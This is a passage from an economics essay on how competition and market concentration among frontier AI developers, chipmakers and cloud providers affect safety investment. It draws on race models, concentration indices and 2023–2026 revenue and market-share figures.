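A supplier could also give one developer a discount. A large enough discount makes the race very safe, because the favoured developer is so far ahead that it can spend freely on precautions, but a small one can make the race more dangerous. Safety may therefore fall before it rises as a market moves from two equal firms towards a monopoly. The safety benefit of a large discount depends on the size of the prize being fixed. Jensen and colleagues note that the benefit isn't guaranteed if the favoured developer would gain from better performance even without a rival.

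The model only partly supports giving a discount to the more careful developer. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that one developer wrongly believes safety is easy. Helping its rival is better if the error is large enough, but helping the overconfident developer may be better if the two disagree only a little. When the careful developer would suffer more from a disaster, helping its rival is often safer. The same pressure makes a reckless developer cut its precautions more than a careful one, so relieving the pressure on the reckless developer can do more good.

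Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them. The model also doesn't allow developers to enter or leave. It is still useful for thinking about chipmakers and cloud providers, because it shows that a supplier's prices can affect safety even if the supplier doesn't care about safety. The sign of the effect depends on $\theta$, which nobody has measured for frontier AI as a whole and which probably differs between kinds of risk.

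### When safety wins customers

The race models assume that precautions put a developer at a disadvantage. In Tsoy's model, which has one provider and several competing firms, precautions can be an advantage. The firms might be travel agencies that use the provider's language model as a chatbot for customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine.

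The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for access. Each firm can add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete as in Cournot's model, except that their products are not identical. If $K$ is the total amount of useful safety data behind a firm's chatbot, the cost of accidents on each sale is $b/K^{\beta}$, which falls as $K$ grows. Let $A$ be the profit a firm loses when its cost per sale rises by a dollar, and let $\lambda$ be the price of a unit of data. (Here $A$, $b$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the letters in the previous model.) The firm keeps buying data until

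$$K = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the firm but not to the industry as a whole, so firms buy more safety data than would maximize their joint profit. In a race, the same desire to take business from rivals makes developers careless, because the faster developer wins.

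Competing firms may buy more data than a cartel would and still buy less when there are more of them. Suppose the firms' products are close substitutes ($\gamma = 0.8$ in the paper's notation, where 1 means identical) and $\beta$ is 1. If the safety data behind each chatbot is 100 when there are two firms, Tsoy's formulas give:

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What the firms choose | 100 | 80 |
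| What would maximize the industry's profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximize profit plus consumers' benefit | 107 | 73 |

With five firms, each sells less, so it has less to gain from reducing the cost of accidents. The firms' choice falls from 100 to 80, while the amount that is best for the industry's profit falls much further. The bottom row leaves out any harm from accidents to consumers that the firms don't pay for, so the five firms don't necessarily take too much care, even though 80 is more than 73.

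The provider can underinvest by a lot. If the firms pay a flat subscription and the provider gets half of what they gain from the model, it collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, given plausible-looking values for the other parameters ($\rho = 0.5$, where $\rho$ measures how well the provider's data suits the firms' tasks). This wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe as long as the firms do enough training themselves to bring the total up to the same $K$. With enough firms, though, the provider does all the safety training, and any shortfall makes the chatbots less safe.

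Tsoy suggests that having several providers wouldn't change these investments. If switching is costly for firms, a rival provider lets them negotiate lower fees but doesn't change the value of extra safety. If so, the number of frontier developers wouldn't affect this kind of safety. But the argument is only sketched in an appendix, and it assumes that firms' attachment to a provider doesn't depend on how safe its model is.

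In this model, it also does not matter whether the law makes the provider or the firms pay for a given accident, because a provider that has to pay charges higher fees. Liability beyond what the firms already pay usually leads to more safety training, but it can lead to less if most of the new cost is unavoidable, because the whole business becomes less profitable.

The paper states that it covers lower-impact errors and does not account for catastrophic risks. In its model, accidents happen often enough that more data predictably reduces them, and the firms pay for them. Neither is necessarily true of a catastrophe. The result that competition encourages safety therefore applies to errors such as bad legal advice and offensive answers, and it would be a mistake to extend it to the disasters in the race models.

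Customers' preferences could still matter a little in a race. Suppose that in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, customers' preference for safe products makes up for half of the score that a team loses by being careful. Each unit of safety then lowers the team's score by half a point, and a leader who is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival can choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2 without falling behind. If customers make up for the whole loss, every team chooses complete safety, however many rivals it has. This applies only to the kinds of safety that customers notice and want.

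### Smaller prizes

Real AI companies don't lose everything by coming second. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows for this by giving every surviving lab a business worth $B$ and the winner an extra prize worth $\Pi$. Arriving first improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys them all.

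Delay lowers the risk because safety researchers have more time to learn. Let $V$ be the reduction in the total risk when all $N$ labs take a month longer. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay whenever $V$ was above the monthly discount rate $r$, the cost of waiting for their profits. A lab that decides alone accepts it only if

$$V \geq Nr + \kappa (N-1)\frac{\Pi}{\Pi + NB}$$

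where $\kappa$ measures how much a head start improves the odds. The first term is $Nr$ because a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk by only $1/N$ as much, but still waits the full month. The second term is the cost of giving rivals a head start.

In the paper's main scenario, three labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it reduced the risk by 0.25 per cent (strictly, if it reduced the cumulative hazard by 0.0025). A lab deciding alone would need a reduction of 8.3 per cent, of which 7.5 comes from the prize. It would need 5.0 per cent if there were two labs and 10.6 per cent if there were four.

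| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two labs | 53% |
| Three labs | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 81% |
| Three labs, head start half as valuable | 49% |
| Three labs, head start worth nothing | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 6% |

The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that three labs would race at the speed in that scenario. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between them are more informative. Halving the value of a head start reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs does. A market where customers can easily switch to a better model later might therefore be safer than one with fewer labs where the first to arrive keeps all the customers.

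The table also assumes that each of $N$ labs contributes $1/N$ of the risk at a given speed, so adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If every lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, but there is no general proof that it must.

In Gan's model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals are more likely to slow down too if the market has fewer labs. The first lab's slowdown improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make a further head start more valuable. They slow down if $\Pi/B$ is more than $N(N-2)$ and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the other always slows down. With three, the others do so only if the prize is worth more than three times $B$, and with four, more than eight times.

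### Other sources of safety and the role of a regulator

The trade-off between speed and safety is also less rigid than most race models assume. A lab can move computing power from customers to safety research without slowing its work on new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts with a lab that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to develop more capable models, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent to serve customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in the same scenario. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period, but every new model arrives on time.

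That result comes from a model of a single lab that faces a regulator and a deadline but no rivals. In a competitive market, a lab might lose its customers to a rival that served them better. Gan's racing model doesn't cover this choice because it fixes the safety share at 5 per cent. Customer revenue doesn't count in that model, so if labs could choose the share, they would move all of the customers' computing power to safety. Some of the conflict between speed and safety therefore results from an assumption about what labs can give up.

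The original race model has no regulator, but a minimum safety standard can be added. Suppose the minimum is 0.5, $e$ is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without the standard, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 because the runner-up might take no precautions. With the standard, the runner-up can't go below 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.7, which is safer than the standard requires and still wins.

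The firms in Tsoy's analysis respond less dramatically to a minimum safety standard. A standard below what they already do has no effect, while a higher one makes them invest more in safety. If the standard is too strict, they may stop using the provider's model, or the provider may leave the market.

A rule that makes labs use more of their computing power for safety can also lead them to go faster. In Gan's model of three racing labs, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The probability would fall further if the labs kept to their old speed. But safer research makes speed less dangerous, so they raise the share for more capable models from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows. If the labs instead keep safety at 5 per cent and follow a common limit on research that delays completion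 by 12 months, the probability falls to 47 per cent.

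## The market for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

The SCP paradigm assumes that firms must take market structure as given for at least some years, but the structure of the frontier AI market has been less stable than that. According to Mint, OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's. For 2026, OpenAI expects $35 billion, less than the $53 billion that Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's stock market listing, expects Anthropic to take in.

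### Changes of leader

In a 2023 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the sales. About a year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4.

Their ranking came from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request. If model A scores $\Delta$ points more than model B, the probability that people prefer A's answer is

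$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1,340, Google's 1,303, xAI's 1,290 and Anthropic's 1,286. At those scores, people would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Google's about 55 per cent of the time, and to Anthropic's about 58 per cent. The original GPT-4 scored 1,186, and people would have preferred the answer from OpenAI's best model to its answer 71 per cent of the time. First place had changed hands several times that year. Anthropic held it briefly in March, Google took it in August, and OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after losing it.

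Revenue took longer to change. Anthropic's revenue was only $386 million in 2024, although its model was nearly as popular with the leaderboard's users as OpenAI's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that it was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

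Mint attributes the reversal largely to product strategy. Anthropic concentrated on models that write code and operate other software, and these became the industry's biggest source of business, while OpenAI spread its efforts over images, voice and consumer products. The market shares of 2026 thus result partly from the firms' own choices, as Fisher argued about IBM.

The two companies also differ on advertising. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. Anthropic has pledged not to run them, because it worries that they could make its Claude models less helpful and give it a reason to build addictive products. This difference seems to support the strategy account, but the firms' positions could also explain it. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, whereas Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and gives up much less by refusing adverts.

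### How concentrated the market is

If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only sellers, their expected revenues for 2026 would give them 60.2 and 39.8 per cent of an $88 billion market. The HHI would be

$$60.2^2 + 39.8^2 \approx 5{,}200$$

or about what two equal firms would score. It would be exactly the same if the companies swapped revenues, so the index can't register a change of leader.

Counting other sellers lowers the HHI considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI would contribute about 2,300 points if small developers together took another $44 billion, and about 1,300 if they took $88 billion. The market stops being highly concentrated, by the American agencies' definition, when small sellers have around $62 billion. But the other sellers include Google, which isn't small. If Google alone had the extra $44 billion, the HHI would be about 3,400.

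Nobody outside Google knows its true market share. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) points out that Google includes much of its AI in its office software and cloud services, so the revenue doesn't show up as model sales.

Surveys of business customers include Google, but they disagree about which company leads. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put Anthropic first, based on a survey of 150 technical managers. About half a year later, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers and found OpenAI far ahead. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. The samples may also explain some of the disagreement, since Menlo included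 start-ups while Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only large companies.

A company's market share also depends on whether it is measured in money or in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic received 65.1 per cent of the money spent there but processed only 30 per cent of the tokens.

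The HHIs below count only the shares shown, so the true values are higher.

| Source | What it measures | Shares in per cent | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Vipra | Spending on generative AI, end of 2023 | OpenAI 39, Microsoft 30, Google 7 | 2,470 |
| The same, with OpenAI and Microsoft as one seller | | OpenAI and Microsoft 69, Google 7 | 4,810 |
| Menlo Ventures | Business use, mid-2025 | Anthropic 32, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9, DeepSeek 1 | 2,131 |
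| The Decoder | Large companies' expected spending, 2026 | OpenAI 53, Anthropic 18, Google 18 | 3,457 |
| TechRadar | Spending through Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 65.1 | 4,238 |
| TechRadar | Tokens through Vercel, July 2026 | Anthropic 30 | 900 |

The second row counts Microsoft and OpenAI as one seller because both sold GPT-4. Almost every measure of spending indicates a highly concentrated market, but none of them determines what counts as part of that market. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion for American businesses' spending on generative AI to $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. OpenAI's $13 billion would be 35 per cent of the smallest figure and less than 1 per cent of the largest.

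A smaller problem is that the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies as revenue and records the cloud companies' fees as an expense. OpenAI leaves out the share that goes to its partners. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the fees came to $351 million in 2025, just under 8 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. If the same proportion held in 2026, subtracting the fees would reduce Anthropic's $53 billion to about $49 billion and lower the two-firm HHI by only about 70 points. This corrects only Anthropic's figure, since OpenAI's still leaves out what Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models itself.

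### Why there may be room for only a few firms

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards concentration mainly to costs. A developer pays once to train a general model and then a smaller amount to adapt it to each use, and serving one more customer is relatively cheap. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, which is $130 per user with a million users but $1.30 with 100 million. Developers benefit from this economy of scale and also from an economy of scope, because the same model can do different tasks, such as checking code and planning a holiday.

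As training gets more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster. The abstract of the journal version, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), mentions the possibility of natural monopolies, meaning markets that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

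Besides costs, another worry is that the AI market could "tip", as the markets for many online platforms did. After years of fierce competition and heavy losses, one or two survivors took nearly everything. Several of the forces behind this are weaker in AI. Unlike a social network, a chatbot works equally well however many people use it. Developers learn from their users' data, but models improve mainly in other ways. Korinek and Vipra also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that if extra data soon stops helping, a firm that is behind can catch up.

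Unlike companies in other industries, an AI developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead may grow. Unless progress gets harder at the same rate, the leader could gain a monopoly that nobody can challenge. The lead has changed hands often since 2023, which suggests that this isn't happening so far, but the feedback loop might not matter much until models are more capable than those of 2024.

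Mergers and exclusive contracts along the supply chain can also increase concentration. A cloud company that owns a developer could deny computing power to the developer's rivals, or charge them more for it. Such a merger could also lower prices, because separate companies may each add a profit margin, while a merged company has an incentive to add only one. The chip market is much more concentrated than the model market, with Nvidia holding an estimated 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024.

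### Spending that grows with the market

A bigger market normally has room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why some industries are exceptions. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the industry. In some industries every firm has to sink about the same amount, such as the price of a factory. In others a firm can attract customers by sinking more, usually into advertising or research. Its rivals then have to match it, so growth in the market leads to larger budgets instead of more firms. Sutton called these costs endogenous because firms choose how much to spend.

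Take AI developers that share $60 billion of gross profit, which is what remains of revenue after the cost of serving customers. Each developer $i$ spends $x_i$ on making its model better, and its share of the customers is

$$\frac{x_i^r}{\sum_j x_j^r}$$

where $r$ measures how strongly customers respond to the extra quality. If $r$ is 1.5, a developer that spends twice as much as a rival gets about 2.8 times as many customers. With $N$ equal developers and a total gross profit of $S$, another dollar of spending pays for itself until each developer spends

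$$x = \frac{r(N-1)}{N^2}\,S$$

Each of them has $S/N$ to cover this, so they avoid a loss only if

$$N \leq \frac{r}{r-1}$$

which is three firms when $r$ is 1.5. The size of the market has dropped out.

| | Gross profit of $60 billion | Gross profit of $240 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms if each needs a fixed $20 billion | 3 | 12 |
| Number of firms if spending wins customers ($r = 1.5$) | 3 | 3 |
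| What each of these firms spends | $20 billion | $80 billion |

The figure of 12 firms in the first row is based on constant prices. In practice, competition would lower prices and leave room for fewer than 12 firms, though more than three. If customers care less about quality and $r$ falls to 1.25, the market in the second row has room for five firms. If $r$ is 1 or below, competition in quality doesn't limit the number of firms.

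Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could be much less concentrated in industries where firms advertised little, such as salt and sugar, but even the largest markets remained concentrated where firms advertised heavily. His theory gives a minimum level of concentration, not an exact number of firms.

Frontier AI resembles the second group. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, while Anthropic and OpenAI alone expect 29 times as much in 2026. Yet the number of leading developers has not grown. Four developers led the ranking in November 2024, and Pejic counts three that dominated until recently. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO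 filing opens the books* (2026), although some of this pays for serving customers. Three years is a short time to test a theory about the long run, and investors' money allows more firms to stay than the market can support. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue.

If Sutton's account fits, technology and customers' tastes determine market structure, so if a government broke up a leading developer, the market might become concentrated again a few years later. The same reasoning applies to safety only where safety attracts customers.

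### The threat of entry

Even a sole seller might behave well if others could easily replace it. In *Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig worked out the extreme case. A market is perfectly contestable if an entrant has the same costs as the established firm, can recover everything it spent when it leaves, and can win customers before the established firm changes its price. If the established firm charges more than cost, a newcomer can enter, take the profit and leave. The price in such a market therefore cannot be inferred from the number of firms.

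David Graham, Daniel Kaplan and David Sibley found in *Efficiency and Competition in the Airline Industry* (1983) that, after the 1978 deregulation, fares were higher on more concentrated routes. The threat of entry therefore did not fully hold fares down, even though entry seemed easy because an airline can move its aircraft to another route if the first one does poorly.

A weaker version of the idea survived, in which a specific, credible entrant influences prices but the abstract possibility of entry isn't enough. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), studied routes where the low-cost airline Southwest already served both airports but did not yet fly between them. The established airlines cut their fares in anticipation, and more than half of Southwest's eventual effect on fares came before its first flight on the route.

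Korinek and Vipra call the frontier AI market contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, because xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. xAI's rise shows that entry is possible, but not that the market is contestable in Baumol's sense. An entrant has to sink billions of dollars first, and a mediocre model soon loses most of its value. Established developers also react within weeks, as OpenAI did when it lost first place.

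Customers are only partly mobile. In Menlo's survey, 11 per cent of teams had switched suppliers in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. But 81 per cent of companies in Andreessen Horowitz's survey used at least three families of models. A company with accounts at three developers can move work between them without switching suppliers.

The threat of entry complicates the argument that a monopolist would have time to be careful. If a sole frontier developer had a credible entrant six months behind it, it could not delay a model for a year without losing its position. The market's HHI would be 10,000, but the developer would have less time for testing than that figure implies.

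### Falling prices and open-weight models

The strongest sign of competition in Korinek and Vipra's paper was the fall in prices. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, or roughly 12 per cent a month. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, which is close to Bertrand's result that two firms can be enough to bring price down to marginal cost.

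Even with such fierce price competition, the market could later become concentrated, as Korinek and Vipra fear. A developer that charges $1 for output that costs $1 to produce has nothing left to pay for training, however much it sells. Eventually some firms have to leave the market or find a way to charge more.

By 2026 Anthropic could charge more than other sellers. The Vercel figures imply that its tokens cost about 4.4 times as much as theirs on average, which customers wouldn't pay if they thought the models were interchangeable. Prices have also risen at times. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (May 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised prices by up to 92 per cent with GPT-5.5. OpenAI later used discounts to undercut Anthropic. Ramp, a payments company that analyses its business customers' spending, found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part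 1* (2026) that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21 per cent in a month. That average can fall because developers cut prices or because customers move to cheaper models.

Many of the cheaper models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own computers. Meta did much to popularize them with its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta lost little by giving its models away because it earned its money from advertising, and that in 2023 it was too far behind to charge for them.

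DeepSeek, a Chinese company, attracted the most attention of any entrant. It said that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, had cost about $5.6 million, or about 4% of the estimate for Gemini Ultra a year earlier. The figure leaves out research and failed experiments, so it is of little use for estimating what a new company would need to spend. It does show that repeating an achievement can be much cheaper than being first. In terms of Sutton's theory, a few leading firms may keep increasing their budgets while a larger group follows at lower cost.

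The gap between leaders and followers depends on the test. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months on its broader capabilities index. The change in method accounts for some of the difference. In September 2026, DSHR's Blog (2026) cited a comparison of seven Chinese and American models by Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI, which found that the American lead was shrinking quickly.

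Estimates of how much businesses use these models vary just as widely:

- Menlo found that the open models' share of business use fell from 19 to 13 per cent in the first half of 2025.
- Bloomberg Opinion (2026) cites a survey of 200 companies in September 2026, in which open-weight models accounted for more than a third of the tokens, up from 23 per cent a year earlier.
- Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8 per cent of businesses that spend money on AI used the platforms that offer most open models. Of these, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

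The last two results are compatible if a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. The typical business on those platforms spent $248 per employee in June 2026, about 23 times the median for all businesses that buy AI. Open models also receive a much smaller share of the spending than of the tokens. If they cost a fifth as much per token as other models, a third of the tokens would account for only 9 per cent of the spending.

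Open models may still influence how the leaders behave, much as Southwest influenced fares on routes it did not yet fly. They limit what a closed developer can charge for ordinary work, which reduces the profit that could pay for testing. They also reduce the benefit of withholding a dangerous capability, because an open model may have it within months and its developer can't recall the copies.

### Few firms can still be close rivals

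We cannot tell from a high HHI whether the firms are racing. In 2024 OpenAI was far ahead of Anthropic in sales but only slightly ahead in quality. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the gap in quality determines how careful the leader can be.

A lead is easier to interpret in months than in benchmark points, because a developer that is three months ahead can spend two more months on testing and still release first. Mint reports that on MirrorCode, a test of programming tasks that take hours or days, OpenAI's leading model from October 2026 did worse than Anthropic's best model from July. Anthropic therefore led by at least three months on these tasks, but its lead may have been smaller or absent in other kinds of work.

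Measures to prevent a monopoly could increase this pressure. Korinek and Vipra discuss requiring developers to share research results and giving outsiders quick access to the leaders' best tools. Both measures would help followers catch up and leave a leader less time for precautions. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety, but they don't measure how much competition harms safety.

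### When safety demands help entrants

Companies often complain that safety rules protect large firms from small ones. A fixed cost of $10 million for documentation would be trivial for Anthropic but might stop a start-up. Korinek and Vipra raise this concern about the European Union's AI Act. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) identified an effect that instead helps small firms.

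In one model of the market, a developer trains on data for two goals, performance and safety, which partly conflict. An established company has a reputation to lose, so it must meet a strict safety standard and accept somewhat worse performance. A new company faces a weaker standard. The amount of data the newcomer needs to match the established company's performance can therefore be limited, even if the established company has an unlimited supply.

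A simplified version shows why. Let a model's performance loss be $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of training data, plus whatever the developer gives up for safety. The established company has unlimited data, so its only loss is the 0.05 that it gives up for safety. A newcomer that gives up nothing matches it when

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 400$$

If the public demands more safety and the established company has to give up 0.10, the newcomer needs only 100 units. If the newcomer has to give up 0.04 and the established company 0.05, the newcomer needs 10,000 units. If both have to give up the same amount, the newcomer never quite catches up.

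Whether safety demands help or hurt newcomers depends on whom they apply to and what kind of cost they impose. Exempting small developers from a rule makes entry easier, but customers who care mainly about performance may then switch to less careful firms. The average model in use could become less safe even if every established company became safer.

The mathematical model uses linear regression, a simple statistical method, instead of real language models. It assumes that safety and performance conflict, which is often untrue of reliability. It also takes each company's safety standard as given, although an established company that keeps losing customers to laxer rivals might lower its own. Still, the result poses a problem for the structure account, because in the model safety conduct influences the number of firms.

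### What could change the structure

Gahntz (2026) argues in *Who Wins AI?* that the structure of the AI market is not settled. His four scenarios depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. He focuses on who would profit in each. The last column of the table adds what the race models and the studies of airlines and banks suggest about safety.

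| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | With many sellers, one firm's restraint delays very little |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | A few sellers with low margins may economize on precautions |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general tasks | Little | A firm well ahead in its own field has time to be careful |
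| Big AI | No | A lot | Secure leaders have large profits to protect, but firms may race to become one |

In the Sutton example, models become interchangeable when $r$ falls, because customers no longer reward a developer for spending more. Specialized Frontiers resembles a case from Sutton's later *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). If customers in different fields want different products, a large research budget in one field doesn't win customers in another, so many firms can survive even in an industry that spends heavily on research.

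The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Falling prices and the growing use of open models suggest that many tasks no longer need the best model, but Anthropic's high prices suggest that the most valuable tasks still do. Pejic expects access to capital to decide the outcome and thinks only Anthropic and Google remain in the race. That may be right, but a similar forecast a year earlier would probably have included OpenAI and might have left out Anthropic.

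According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify the leading developers' current valuations. These developers have already made commitments that depend on it. Reuters reports that by early 2026 Anthropic had made long-term commitments to pay more than $417 billion for computing power. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $3.5 billion a month, which the company would owe whether or not it had a new model to sell. A delay for safety testing would therefore be expensive even if Anthropic had no rivals.

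## Chipmakers and cloud providers as suppliers and investors

Anthropic owes most of that money to a few suppliers, some of which also own shares in it and sell competing models. Nobody can train a frontier model without chips and data centres, so these suppliers could in principle refuse to serve a careless developer. But they earn more when developers train and sell more.

### The layers beneath the developers

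Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs most of them. 虎嗅网's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put Nvidia's market share at about 90 per cent in August 2026. IBTimes Australia's *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) put it at 80 to 85 per cent earlier in the year.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and, according to IBTimes Australia, does nearly 90 per cent of the most advanced chip manufacturing. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on a chip.

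Most developers rent at least some of their accelerators from cloud providers. The cloud shares below are Synergy Research Group's estimates, from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Nvidia's margin comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the cloud margins come from Qian's *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (2026). The gross margins look higher than the operating margins partly because they do not subtract research and other running costs.

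| Layer | Largest sellers' shares | Minimum HHI | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 51% gross (2024) |
| Most advanced chip manufacturing | TSMC nearly 90% | About 8,000 | 56% gross (2024) |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia about 90% | 8,100 | 74.8% gross (August to October 2026) |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,293 | Amazon 38.7%, Google 36.2% operating (third quarter of 2026) |

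The cloud market is only moderately concentrated by the HHI. Besides the three largest companies, ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists five with 2 to 4 per cent each, which raise the index to about 1,340. But the eight together have 76 per cent of the market, and Bain found high profits in industries where the top eight had at least 70 per cent.

Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some newer companies, known as "neoclouds", have also entered the market, such as CoreWeave, and they mainly rent out AI chips. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) puts them at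 5 per cent of the whole cloud market and a much larger share of the AI part.

### High profits and high barriers

Nvidia fits Bain's prediction well because it has all three advantages he looked for. Many AI programs rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and rewriting them for another chip takes time, so customers prefer the brand they know. A competitor has to spend heavily on design before its first sale. Nvidia has also reserved scarce supplies. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments for supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier.

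虎嗅网 puts the price of a top Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000 and Nvidia's margin at about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's. A $30,000 chip sold at a 75 per cent margin costs $7,500 to make and would sell for about $16,700 at a 55 per cent margin.

ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, yet its margin is lower than Nvidia's. This is consistent with Bain's data, in which concentration hardly affected profits once an industry was above the threshold. ASML also sells to very few customers and depends on them nearly as much as they depend on it.

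The timing fits Bain less well. Nvidia already dominated data-centre graphics processors in the year to January 2023, when its gross margin was about 57 per cent, lowered partly by write-offs of unsold stock. A year later, after ChatGPT set off a rush for chips, the margin was about 73 per cent. Demand had changed much more than concentration. Bain's own figures came from unusual years, and Nvidia's current ones may too, since customers want more chips than TSMC can make. Nvidia's defenders can also use Fisher's argument about IBM. Nvidia started building CUDA in the mid-2000s, when few people wanted it, so its profits may be the reward for a gamble.

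Recent price rises are also ambiguous. Mint's *Nvidia's trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in* reported in August 2026 that some large customers faced price increases of more than 15 per cent on servers with Nvidia's chips. But Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) reported that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 per cent in the following quarter, so rising costs probably explain part of the increase.

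### Customers that make their own chips

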